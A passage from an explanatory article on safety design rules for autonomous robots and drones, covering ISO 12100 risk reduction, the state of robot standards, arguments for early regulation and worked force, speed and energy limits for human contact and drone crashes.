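# Design rules for safe autonomous robots and drones

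## What design rules are and which ones exist

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements while it carries out a task. It may be a mechanical arm on a factory floor, a wheeled cart in a hospital corridor or a humanoid, a robot built roughly like a person. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and an autonomous drone flies some or all of its route without commands from the ground. Most of the safety vocabulary for robots comes from the older field of industrial machinery, and above all from *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers call ISO 12100. It is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

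In it, harm means physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot motor or a heavy body that may topple. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, which is why a large hazard can carry a small risk: a powerful arm behind a locked fence is as powerful as before, but it rarely gets the chance to hurt anyone. The definitions are narrower than everyday speech. ISO leaves damage to property, domestic animals and the environment outside the standard, so a household robot that treads on the cat has done no harm in this sense. (A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps that limit but adds that the same method works for other kinds of damage.)

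A design rule is a requirement on how a machine is built, including its software, rather than on how people use it. Debates about robot safety often confuse design rules with rules on use, and rules on the physical machine with rules on what its software does. Suppose a robot arm could hit a worker on the head. A rule on construction could limit the power of the arm's motors so that it can't strike hard, whatever the software commands. A rule on software behaviour could require the controller to slow the arm when a person comes near, which works only if the software recognises the person. A rule on use could forbid workers to enter the area while the arm is running, but it would depend on the workers obeying it. The maker has to satisfy the rules on construction and software before selling the machine, while the owner has to make sure the rule on use is followed every day.

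Real documents can mix these kinds of rule, so it makes more sense to sort single requirements than whole documents. The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, published in 2026 by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade body, is a fairly pure rule on use. It covers what users of industrial mobile robots must do in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). The mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that China's industry ministry proposed on 2 December 2026 is mostly about behaviour. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026) reports that the robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are on, and could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them. But the proposal would also give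 every robot a tamper-proof identifier, which is a rule on construction.

### The order of measures in ISO 12100

Under ISO 12100, the designer first writes down the limits of the machine: what people will use it for, how much space it moves in, and how long it will last. The designer uses these limits to list the hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO defines as use that the designer did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. The designer then estimates the severity and probability of harm from each hazard and judges whether the risk needs reducing. If it does, the designer chooses measures in a fixed order of preference.

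The first step is inherently safe design, in which the designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the machine itself, without guards or protective devices. The second is safeguarding against what the designer cannot reasonably remove that way, for example with a fence or a pressure-sensitive mat that stops the machine when someone steps on it. Information for use, meaning signs, signals and the manual, comes last. An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains this order. Measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, but experience had shown that even good safeguards can fail, that people bypass them, and that people do not always follow instructions. The 2010 edition consolidated the 2003 text without technical change, so this reasoning still applies to the current rule.

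Suppose a workshop wants a robot arm to lift five-kilogram metal castings from a conveyor onto a table, and castings occasionally jam. The designer's list of hazards might include the arm crushing a hand against the table, swinging a casting into someone's head, dropping a casting when the power fails, or starting up while somebody is reaching in. The list should also include workers freeing jammed castings by hand while the arm is live, because this is predictable even though nobody intended it.

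A crushed hand would be a severe injury, and a worker might expose a hand several times a shift, so the risk is too high to accept. The designer can reduce it a good deal through design alone, with measures that don't depend on a working sensor or an attentive person. Moving the point where castings jam to somewhere outside the arm's reach removes the reason for putting a hand in. Lowering the table keeps the gap under the gripper wider than a hand. A gripper held shut by a spring keeps hold of its casting during a power cut. If the job allows a slower arm, the designer can also use smaller motors.

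The remaining hazard is an arm moving a lump of metal at head height, which design cannot remove because that movement is the arm's job. The designer therefore puts a fence around the arm, with an interlocking gate. The arm cannot run until the gate is shut, and if someone opens the gate during operation, the control system brings the arm to a safe state, the condition a machine should enter after a fault or a stop command so that it can do no harm. The gate switch and the circuits behind it form a safety function, a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk, so the designer has to show how reliably it works. Engineers grade this reliability by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), with each level tied to a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

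The fence creates a new hazard, because a colleague could restart the arm with someone still inside, so the designer repeats the process. Putting the restart button where its user can see the whole enclosure removes much of that risk. The manual and signs address the remaining risk, and the workshop adds safe working procedures, supervision, protective equipment and training, which ISO lists separately from the designer's measures. Starting instead with a sign telling people to keep their hands clear would have been cheapest, but the sign would fail once someone was in a hurry.

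All of this depends on the first step, the list of limits. For an arm with one job, the list fits on a page. A generalist robot, one that takes open-ended instructions and attempts many kinds of task, has no such list, and a designer can hardly estimate the risk of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. ISO has begun to address this problem. Its 2025 draft adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to the step where designers look for hazards, and includes new passages on remote software updates and cybersecurity. These additions give designers another source of hazards to look for, but they don't supply the missing list of tasks.

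### How a standard comes about

ISO's standards are written by technical committees, which any interested national body may join. The committee for robotics is ISO/TC 299. Once the national bodies agree to take up a proposal, a working group of experts writes a working draft. The whole committee then reviews the next version, called the committee draft. At the enquiry stage, ISO's member bodies vote and comment on the draft. They then have two months to vote on a final draft, and ISO publishes the standard if at least 75% of those voting approve it. ISO's catalogue labels these stages 20 (working draft), 30 (committee draft), 40 (enquiry), 50 (final draft) and 60 (publication).

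ISO 13482, the standard for robots that serve people outside factories, is a clear example of how long revising a standard can take. The current edition dates from February 2014, and ISO began revising it in November 2021. Comments on the committee draft closed in September 2023. The enquiry vote on the draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), ran from 27 August to 19 November 2024, and the text reached the final-draft stage in July 2025. In June 2026, more than four and a half years after the revision began, ISO's *Robotics* entry for the final draft still showed it in the approval phase.

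Drafts can also fail. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision Evolution, and Conflict with Regulation* (2026), a consultancy's slides, describes the attempt to replace ISO 12100 itself. The first enquiry draft received negative votes at the European standards body CEN, and the second received them at both CEN and ISO. The points in dispute included the protection of moving transmission parts. This is one firm's account, but it is consistent with Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), which lists a third enquiry vote starting on 20 July 2026 and lasting twelve weeks. Designers work from the 2010 edition until a new one is approved.

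Standards for machinery form a hierarchy. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, give concepts and methods for all machines. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as safety distances or noise (B1), or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls (B2). Type-C standards give detailed requirements for handling the hazards of one kind of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from the general standards. If no type-C standard covers a robot, its maker has to reason from general principles, and two makers may do so quite differently.

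ISO standards are not law, but a company has little choice about complying once customers or regulators ask for certification, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). Countries also adopt ISO's texts as their own standards. The United States and Canada adopted the previous edition of the industrial robot standard as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025). In the European Union, a product that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer may prove safety another way, but it then has to argue the case itself.

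### The robot standards and the gap between them

ISO divides ground robots mainly by where they work. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Nobody can fully assess the risk of an arm until it has a gripper, a task and a location, so a second part covers the finished application. In the workshop above, the arm's manufacturer would follow Part 1, and the firm that adds the gripper, table and fence would follow Part 2. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), or ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks and their systems.

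ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry. The 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, is about personal care robots in non-medical uses. The draft revision extends the scope to service robots in homes and businesses, and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, toys, flying and waterborne robots, and military robots. A robot with several intended uses is covered if any one of those uses is, which should matter for humanoids sold for both factories and households. The draft addresses hazards ranging from batteries and the robot's shape to collisions and falls. For most of them, it follows the order in ISO 12100: inherently safe design, safeguarding, information for use. It also lists "Autonomous decisions and actions", so a robot's wrong choice counts as a hazard just as a sharp edge or a hot surface does.

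Two further projects are at an early stage. ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, is a type-C standard for mobile robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 25874 is a type-B1 standard. ISO's *Robotics* entry for it lists requirements common to service and industrial robots but excludes the robots that ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already cover. As worded, it would mostly apply to machines that fall between those two standards. The table gives the stage of each draft listed in ISO's catalogue in June 2026.

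| Standard | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Industrial robots (Part 1); their applications and robot cells (Part 2) | In force since February 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots | In force since June 2023; due for revision |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, non-industrial and non-medical | In force; revision under way |
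| ISO 13482, revision | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Final draft, approval phase (50.00) |
| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots on the ground, except self-balancing ones and industrial trucks | Working draft, comments closed (20.60) |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Second working draft, comments closed (20.60) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial mobile robots | Committee draft, consultation open (30.20) |

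None of these standards covers drones, which fall to aviation authorities.

The last row addresses a gap in the standards for self-balancing robots, also called dynamically stable robots, which fall if their active control stops. They include most two-legged humanoids, four-legged robots and machines that balance on two wheels. When national standards bodies received a proposal for a standard on these robots in spring 2025, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, published the reasoning behind it: ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving about, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial settings. A humanoid carrying boxes in a warehouse therefore had no type-C standard of its own, although companies were already using such machines.

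ISO approved the project in May 2025. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. It also reports that Franklin expects publication around May 2028, after 36 months, which she calls fast for standards work. That date looks optimistic given how the revision of ISO 13482 has gone. The group defined the machines by how they stay upright because the industry could not agree on what counts as a humanoid, including how many arms and legs it must have and whether it can have wheels.

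According to ISO's *Robotics* entry for the committee draft, the new standard will cover only robots in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so a humanoid in a shop would come under ISO 13482 instead. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. Some humanoids can walk either by themselves or under remote control, and the scope does not specify how makers should treat a robot that switches between the two. ISO will develop a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into a working site, where somebody decides what they carry and who walks past them.

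## The argument for setting rules before robots spread

Makers are selling humanoid robots in large numbers while the standards for them are still drafts. Whether standards should come first is part of an older question about technology in general, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people can see the harms, companies and users depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

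The dilemma alone doesn't favour early rules, because a regulator who acts early acts in ignorance. Collingridge mostly drew a different lesson from it. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of putting a mistaken decision right. Anyone who wants robot rules now therefore has to show that the early ignorance is less severe for robots than he supposed, while the later difficulty is just as bad. The argument needs four premises:

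1. Designs become costly to change once fleets and suppliers depend on them.
2. Designers can already foresee the main hazards.
3. Copies of a robot share software, so one fault repeats across a fleet.
4. Waiting for the rules costs less than the harm they prevent.

### How far robots and drones have already spread

An official at China's industry ministry said in October 2026 that the country expected to make more than 100,000 humanoids that year (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Global Times reports that it made over 40,000 in the first half of the year. The head of a Chinese industry body gave the same figure for shipments and said it was 97% of the world total, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

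Market researchers count far fewer. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* cites an estimate by the firm International Data of nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in those six months. The two figures may cover different machines, or the official one may be a running total. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* puts Chinese shipments for 2025 at 14,400, and adding that to the lower estimate gives just under 40,000. Even by the lower estimate, the industry shipped more humanoids in half a year than Chinese makers did in all of 2025.

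The rules are on a slower schedule. In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). ISO's standard for self-balancing industrial robots is due around May 2028. Even if Chinese output stayed at 100,000 a year, factories would build about 140,000 more humanoids before then.

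Drones are already common. *Drones by the Numbers* (2025), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), listed 837,513 registered drones in November 2025, 453,635 of them commercial. The total has hardly changed since March 2022, when DroneXL (2022) reported 854,694. The register probably undercounts hobby drones, since a hobbyist can put several aircraft under one number. It is too late to set rules before drones spread, but regulators can still set them early for new uses, such as flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the pilot cannot see the aircraft.

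### Designs become costly to change

If a maker discovers before production starts that its humanoid's elbow can close hard enough to break a child's finger, an engineer can choose a weaker motor or widen the gap in the joint. A year later, either change is harder because the maker has a contract with the motor supplier, a frame sized for the original motor and several thousand robots in customers' homes.

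By Collingridge's own criteria, however, robots should be fairly easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list his signs of an inflexible technology as long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Personal robots are very different. The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells them from 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Software also controls much of a robot's behaviour, and the maker can change it remotely, for example by lowering the speed limit overnight if a robot walks too fast near people.

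But an update can't make a robot lighter or add a brake it was built without. It can reduce the force the software commands from a motor, but not the force the motor could exert if the software failed. Small, cheap machines also end up with a great many owners, and the owner of a $3,000 household robot has no safety department. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies have handled dangerous technologies, attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to the technically competent organisations that run a limited number of facilities or standardised aircraft.

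The best-documented test of this premise is remote identification for US drones. Like an electronic number plate, it broadcasts a drone's identity and position by radio so that police and other airspace users can tell whose it is. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to develop this capability, according to the encyclopedia article *Remote ID*. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that owners had registered a million drones by early 2018, when no rule required those drones to have remote identification.

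The FAA published its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, on 15 January 2021, and it took effect that April after a short delay. Manufacturers had to build remote identification into most new drones from 16 September 2022. Pilots had to comply by 16 September 2023, after which they could fly drones without it only in designated areas or under a few exceptions.

Many makers enabled remote identification on existing drones through a software update, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Owners of other drones had to buy a separate broadcast module. In August 2023, the business aviation association NBAA (2023) warned that many modules were on backorder. The FAA then postponed enforcement because some operators couldn't find a module. The postponement ended on 16 March 2024, according to RotatePilot's *FAA Remote ID Compliance Now Mandatory for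 All Part 107 Operators* (2026). Congress had asked for the capability more than seven years earlier.

An add-on module is also inferior to built-in remote identification. A drone with the built-in version broadcasts the position of the pilot's control station, while a module broadcasts the takeoff location instead. The FAA also requires the pilot of a drone with a module to keep the drone in sight for the whole flight, so adding a module doesn't permit flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

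Still, the case only partly supports the premise. Writing the rule took more than half of those seven years, whereas the shortage of modules delayed enforcement by six months. The retrofit was also unusually easy, because an owner can attach a small radio to a finished drone, while no add-on can make a finished humanoid lighter. The premise is therefore strong for the robot's body but much weaker for behaviour that the maker can change with an update.

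### The main hazards are already foreseeable

Collingridge assumed that when a technology is new, its harms are obscure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* disputes this, because a new product can cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Most of the successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over the previous forty years involved harms of this kind. For example, regulators could know how smoke from a new factory process would affect people's lungs without understanding everything about the process.

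Much of the danger from robots is familiar. A 60-kilogram robot that topples onto someone injures them the same way a 60-kilogram cupboard would. Moving joints can trap fingers, propellers can cut skin, and damaged batteries can burn. ISO's draft standard for service robots already lists such hazards, none of which depends on how intelligent the robot is.

The same article names three groups of risk that societies have found hard to manage, and two of them fit robots rather well. One is risks that depend on how people respond to the technology. For instance, nobody can tell in advance how many people will become emotionally dependent on a household robot, the harm that China's proposed ethics standard is meant to prevent. The other is risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a phrase that nearly defines a generalist robot, which has no fixed list of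 tasks.

Some rules don't need that list. A robot too light and weak to break a bone will remain so even when its owner asks it to do something nobody anticipated. Writing a rule about which objects it may hand to a toddler takes much more knowledge of what can go wrong, and the people who write it will have to revise it as they learn. That is one reason to work on safety throughout development instead of leaving it to a test at the end. The second premise is therefore sound for physical hazards, which also depend most on the parts of the robot that are hard to change. Collingridge's worry about ignorance still applies to social harms and open-ended tasks.

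### One fault, many copies

Robots of the same model run the same program, so a situation that causes one to fail will probably cause the others to fail too, whereas human workers' mistakes vary from person to person. A failure too rare to notice on a single robot can become routine across a fleet. Fleets are already large enough for this to matter. Unitree, another Chinese maker, has built between 10,000 and 20,000 of its G1 humanoids since May 2024, according to its founder's estimate in Global Times.

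DroneXL (2026) describes FAA-funded research in which the Chinese company DJI accounted for more than 96% of the drones that sensors detected at 64 US sites. A fault in code that several DJI models share could therefore affect a large part of the American drone fleet. The 96% figure is not an estimate of how many American drones a single bug could ground, because the sensors detected only drones that broadcast remote identification, and software may differ among DJI's many models.

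The best reply to this premise is that shared software lets the maker correct every copy once a fault appears in one robot, which no employer can do with its staff. A fleet of identical robots might therefore become safer than a mixed fleet, since the maker could use each robot's accident to improve all the others.

For this to work, somebody has to notice, trace and fix the fault, and the fleet keeps growing in the meantime. PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later. At that pace, a fault that took two weeks to trace would by then be in twice as many robots. An update can also introduce a new fault to every connected robot in a night, whereas a bad batch of motors affects only the robots that contain them.

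A correction also requires a maker that is still in business. Global Times reports that China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers and that the industry is consolidating. Some of those firms will presumably close, leaving customers with robots that nobody is responsible for updating. The ease of updating is therefore a reason to set some rules early, covering how makers test an update, how a robot returns to the previous version, and who maintains the software if the company fails. Designing for these rules now would cost little, and makers would remain free to change what the software does.

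### What waiting costs

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what the comparison in the fourth premise depends on. Suppose a guard over a robot's elbow costs $40 if the designer includes it from the start and $400 if a technician fits it later. A company is about to sell 50,000 robots, and nobody is sure that the guard is necessary. Requiring it now costs $2 million. Waiting costs nothing if the guard proves unnecessary and $20 million if it proves necessary. The two policies therefore cost the same on average when the chance of needing the guard is 10% ($40 divided by $400), and above that threshold the early rule costs less. Injuries that happen before the retrofit lower the threshold, which favours the early rule. But if the rule also keeps useful robots off the market for a year, the lost benefits raise the threshold, perhaps greatly.

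Those lost benefits can include lives. Crassidis, a mechanical engineer who studies drones, lists search and rescue, power-line inspection and the delivery of transplant organs among the uses of longer drone flights. If a rule delays an organ delivery service by a year, the fourth premise has to include the harm to patients who miss a transplant as well as to people whom a falling drone might hit.

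The effect of a late rule depends on what people may do without it. Humanoid makers can sell their robots before a dedicated standard exists, so the public bears the risk of a late rule. Almost every US drone pilot, by contrast, has to keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants an exemption, so a late rule on flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) holds back services that need such flights. An early rule would let those companies start sooner. Keller Cliffton, who runs the drone delivery company Zipline, made this point at an industry event in July 2026. He said that investors need to know what the regulations will be, and that leaving them guessing would be the fastest way to stop private investment (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

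One could also question whether early rules are needed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which regulation lags behind a technology and then catches up, as it did when countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. As the activity grows, controls become easier to argue for, and engineers find cheaper ways to meet them. The article counts this as success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Most robot accidents would meet that condition for society as a whole, since a country could still fix its rules after a few hundred crushed hands. But the injured people might reasonably want earlier protection, particularly where a known hazard had a cheap remedy.

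Remote identification shows how long a retrofit can take, but not how much harm the rule prevented, so it doesn't settle the comparison. According to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026), reports of drones near US airports nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, two years after full enforcement began. But sightings are a poor measure of danger, and there might have been more without the rule.

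### Early rules can freeze a poor design

Regulators may know about a hazard before anyone knows the best remedy for it. An early rule may require the remedy available at the time, and makers then have to keep using it after a better one appears. US officials gave this as a reason for taking their time over the BVLOS rule. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 but had not issued the final rule by early December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. At the July event where Cliffton spoke, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the US Department of Transportation, said the transport secretary had wanted a full discussion about "locking ourselves into technology", FedScoop reports. The department didn't want a rule so prescriptive that it would be "tied in knots" within a few years, with new technology available that nobody was allowed to use. Meachum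 added that the secretary didn't want to protect established companies from newer competitors.

His worry is reasonable, and the history of remote identification shows how it might have come true. In its 2019 proposal, the FAA wanted drones to send their data over the internet to outside service companies. According to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*, a notice from an association of airport executives, the FAA dropped this requirement from the final rule, citing technical and regulatory problems. If the FAA had rushed the first version into law, drone makers would have had to build in a network connection that the agency came to regard as a mistake.

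The usual answer is a performance-based rule, which states the result a product must achieve and leaves the method open. Under the FAA's final remote identification rule, for example, anyone may propose a method of compliance, and makers may use it once the FAA has accepted it. An equivalent rule for humanoids might limit how hard a robot can hit a person without specifying the motor, the padding or the sensor. But a small maker will usually want a ready-made method instead of inventing and defending its own, and ready-made methods tend to come from standards bodies. If a standard takes more than four years to revise, as ISO 13482 has, it can hold makers to an old design even when the law is flexible. China's draft plan for humanoid standards includes "dynamic updates" as a principle, which will help only if the committees work much faster.

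Collingridge's idea of control cost suggests another way to choose, because some mistakes in a rule are easier to undo than others. If a weight limit for household robots turns out to be too strict, the regulator can raise it, and every robot sold under the old limit still complies. If the limit is too loose, tightening it leaves thousands of heavy robots in people's homes, which no module can fix. A rule that names a particular technology is harder to withdraw whether it is too strict or too loose, because suppliers will have invested in the technology and will lobby to keep the rule. This favours strict early limits on the robot's body and broad requirements elsewhere, although a limit that is too strict still prevents useful robots from being built.

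## Limits on force, speed, mass and energy

A 200-gram toy robot can drive into a toddler's ankle at full speed without hurting anyone, even if it fails to recognise the toddler or its software has a bug. Inherently safe design, the first step in ISO 12100, is appealing for machines that choose their own movements because a machine that can't hit hard enough to injure anyone is harmless in a collision even when it makes a wrong decision.

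Few useful robots are as harmless as the toy. Robot arms sold for work beside people usually combine a light, rounded structure with force limits in the controller. These limits are safety functions, and they protect people only while the sensors and circuits work.

### How ISO chose its limits for contact

The most detailed limits for robots that touch people come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. It describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a space, of which only power and force limiting lets the robot keep moving as it touches someone. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO moved the contact limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for finished robot applications. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) adds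 that the annex is informative, which means its tables of numbers are guidance even though limiting power and force is a requirement.

ISO's contact limits come mostly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed an instrument against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the load at which pressure became painful. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. The tests used slow, steady pressure. Because tissue tolerates more force for an instant, ISO allows at least twice as much in most contacts shorter than half a second.

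ISO/TS 15066 sets the sustained limit at 65 newtons for the face, 140 for the chest or hand, 160 for the forearm and 220 for the thigh. A 14-kilogram weight resting on a hand presses with about 140 newtons. The specification gives no doubled limit for the face or skull.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A programmer setting a robot arm's speed needs to know what speed will keep the force of a collision below the limit. ISO's model treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses, m_R and m_H, are the portions of the robot's and the person's mass involved in the impact. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the person's flesh. The model assumes that the robot hits the person at speed v while the person stands still.

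The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. The collision doesn't change their total momentum, so that shared speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The two together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is:

E = ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k), so if F is the highest permitted force, the highest permitted speed follows:

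F²/(2k) = ½μv², so v = F/√(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 reaches this result by assuming that the robot and person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, before any rebound.

Suppose an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts is carrying a 2-kilogram load when it hits someone's forearm. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 10 kilograms. It assigns the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, and limits the force of a brief contact to 320 newtons. At that limit, the flesh can absorb 320²/(2 × 40,000) = 1.28 joules. The reduced mass is 10 × 2/12 = 1.67 kilograms, so the permitted speed is √(2 × 1.28/1.67), or about 1.24 metres per second, a slow walking pace.

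A forearm resting on a table can't recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass and μ rises to the full 10 kilograms. The sustained limit of 160 newtons is also the safer choice, because the robot may keep pressing. The permitted speed falls to 160/√(10 × 40,000) = 0.25 metres per second, a fifth of the earlier figure. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include this trapped case, but Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating it separately. The table repeats both calculations for other parts of the body, with the same robot arm and ISO's values for the person.

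| Body part | Sustained force limit (N) | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Permitted speed, free to recoil (m/s) | Permitted speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 | 0.6 | 75 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Forearm | 160 | 2 | 40 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Chest | 140 | 40 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Thigh | 220 | 75 | 50 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

A hand can tolerate contact with a faster arm in open air, where it is light enough to be pushed away, than in any other case, and the limit is slowest when the hand is trapped against a table. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of ISO 10218-2, in the same family of standards, used a simpler rule that treated any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. That rule conflicts with the collision model, which gives a limit below 0.25 metres per second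 for this arm and a trapped hand.

Designers can raise the permitted speed by making the arm lighter or softer. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes collision tests on commercial arms with padded covers. In a trapping scenario where ISO/TS 15066 allowed 0.13 metres per second, an arm could safely move at 0.45 metres per second if its cover also triggered the emergency stop. The padding works without power or software, but the part of the gain that comes from the emergency stop depends on a working circuit.

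The robot's effective mass is one of the less reliable inputs to the calculation. It depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and estimating it as half the moving mass ignores both. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is often too cautious, which reduces productivity, but that in some postures it is too low and permits a dangerous speed. The body part is also uncertain because most factory robots can't detect whether they are about to hit a chest or a hand, so their programmers have to assume the worst possible contact.

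Software can also limit energy directly. In a "virtual energy tank", the controller has a fixed energy budget and can't put more than that into the robot's motion. The method works even with a learned controller, which chooses actions using a model trained on data. But an engineer has to guess the budget in advance. If it is too small, the robot stops before finishing its task, and if it is very large, the tank hardly restrains the robot.

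### Drones: limits for a rare crash

Drones seldom touch people on purpose, so their limits are designed for crashes. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, as adopted in 2019, sorts drones for low-risk flights into classes, mainly by take-off weight. Class C0 is for drones under 250 grams, C2 for those under 4 kilograms, and C3 and C4 for those under 25 kilograms. A drone can qualify for class C1 if it weighs less than 900 grams or if its maker shows that it would transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head when striking it at terminal velocity, the steady speed a falling object eventually reaches.

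A 0.9-kilogram drone has 80 joules of kinetic energy at √(2 × 80/0.9) = 13.3 metres per second, or 48 kilometres per hour. Without air resistance, it would reach that speed after falling 9 metres. Class C1 allows up to 19 metres per second in level flight, at which the same drone has 162 joules. The weight limit therefore admits drones with twice the 80 joules allowed by the alternative test. The gap is smaller in practice, because a light plastic drone that bends or glances off the head transmits only part of its energy.

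The FAA's 2021 rule on flights over people has four categories. Category 1 is for drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. A heavier drone fits Category 2 if the injury it causes would be less severe than that from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, about 15 joules. Category 3 raises the figure to 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules, with tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly over people. Drones in Categories 1 to 3 must have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. Category 4 is for drones with an airworthiness certificate. The American figures aren't directly comparable with the European 80 joules, because the FAA's benchmark is the injury from a rigid object, while the EU's is the energy that reaches the head.

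Research has not settled on a threshold that either regulator could have adopted directly. *Capability caution in UAV design* (Cawthorne and Devos, 2020) cites studies that put the energy a person's head, chest or abdomen can take without serious injury at 25 to 200 joules. It also cites estimates that drones under 250 grams are harmless and that those above about 2 kilograms can kill. A blunt drone that breaks apart on impact does less damage than a rigid one of the same weight.

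### Why 800 joules may bruise or kill

A 90-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres when it topples releases about 800 joules (90 × 9.8 × 0.9). That is about ten times the EU's figure for drones, but the injury would not necessarily be ten times worse.

How badly a falling robot hurts someone depends largely on where its energy goes. If the robot brushes someone's shoulder on its way down, the floor absorbs nearly all of the 800 joules. If its metal elbow lands on the head of a person lying on that floor, the head can't recoil, and a small area of bone absorbs a large share. Zanella and colleagues similarly note that a needle can cause sharp pain while a foam ball with the same energy causes none. The rate of transfer also matters. Some researchers have linked it to the severity of head injuries, and several recent control methods limit a robot's power as well as its total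 energy.

A limit also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. The forearm in the worked example could absorb only 1.28 joules, while the EU lets a drone transmit nearly 80 joules to a head. The ISO limit is meant to spare a worker pain from a robot arm that may touch him several times a week, whereas the drone rules are meant to prevent serious injury in an accident that most people will never experience. For household robots, regulators would have to decide whether they are trying to prevent pain or serious injury, and that choice could change the permitted energy by a factor of 50 or more.

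Energy is still useful for comparing similar designs. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres releases about 200 joules, a quarter of what the larger robot releases, because it is lighter and shorter. Its maker can achieve this reduction without predicting how, where or on whom the robot will fall.

### When the person is a child

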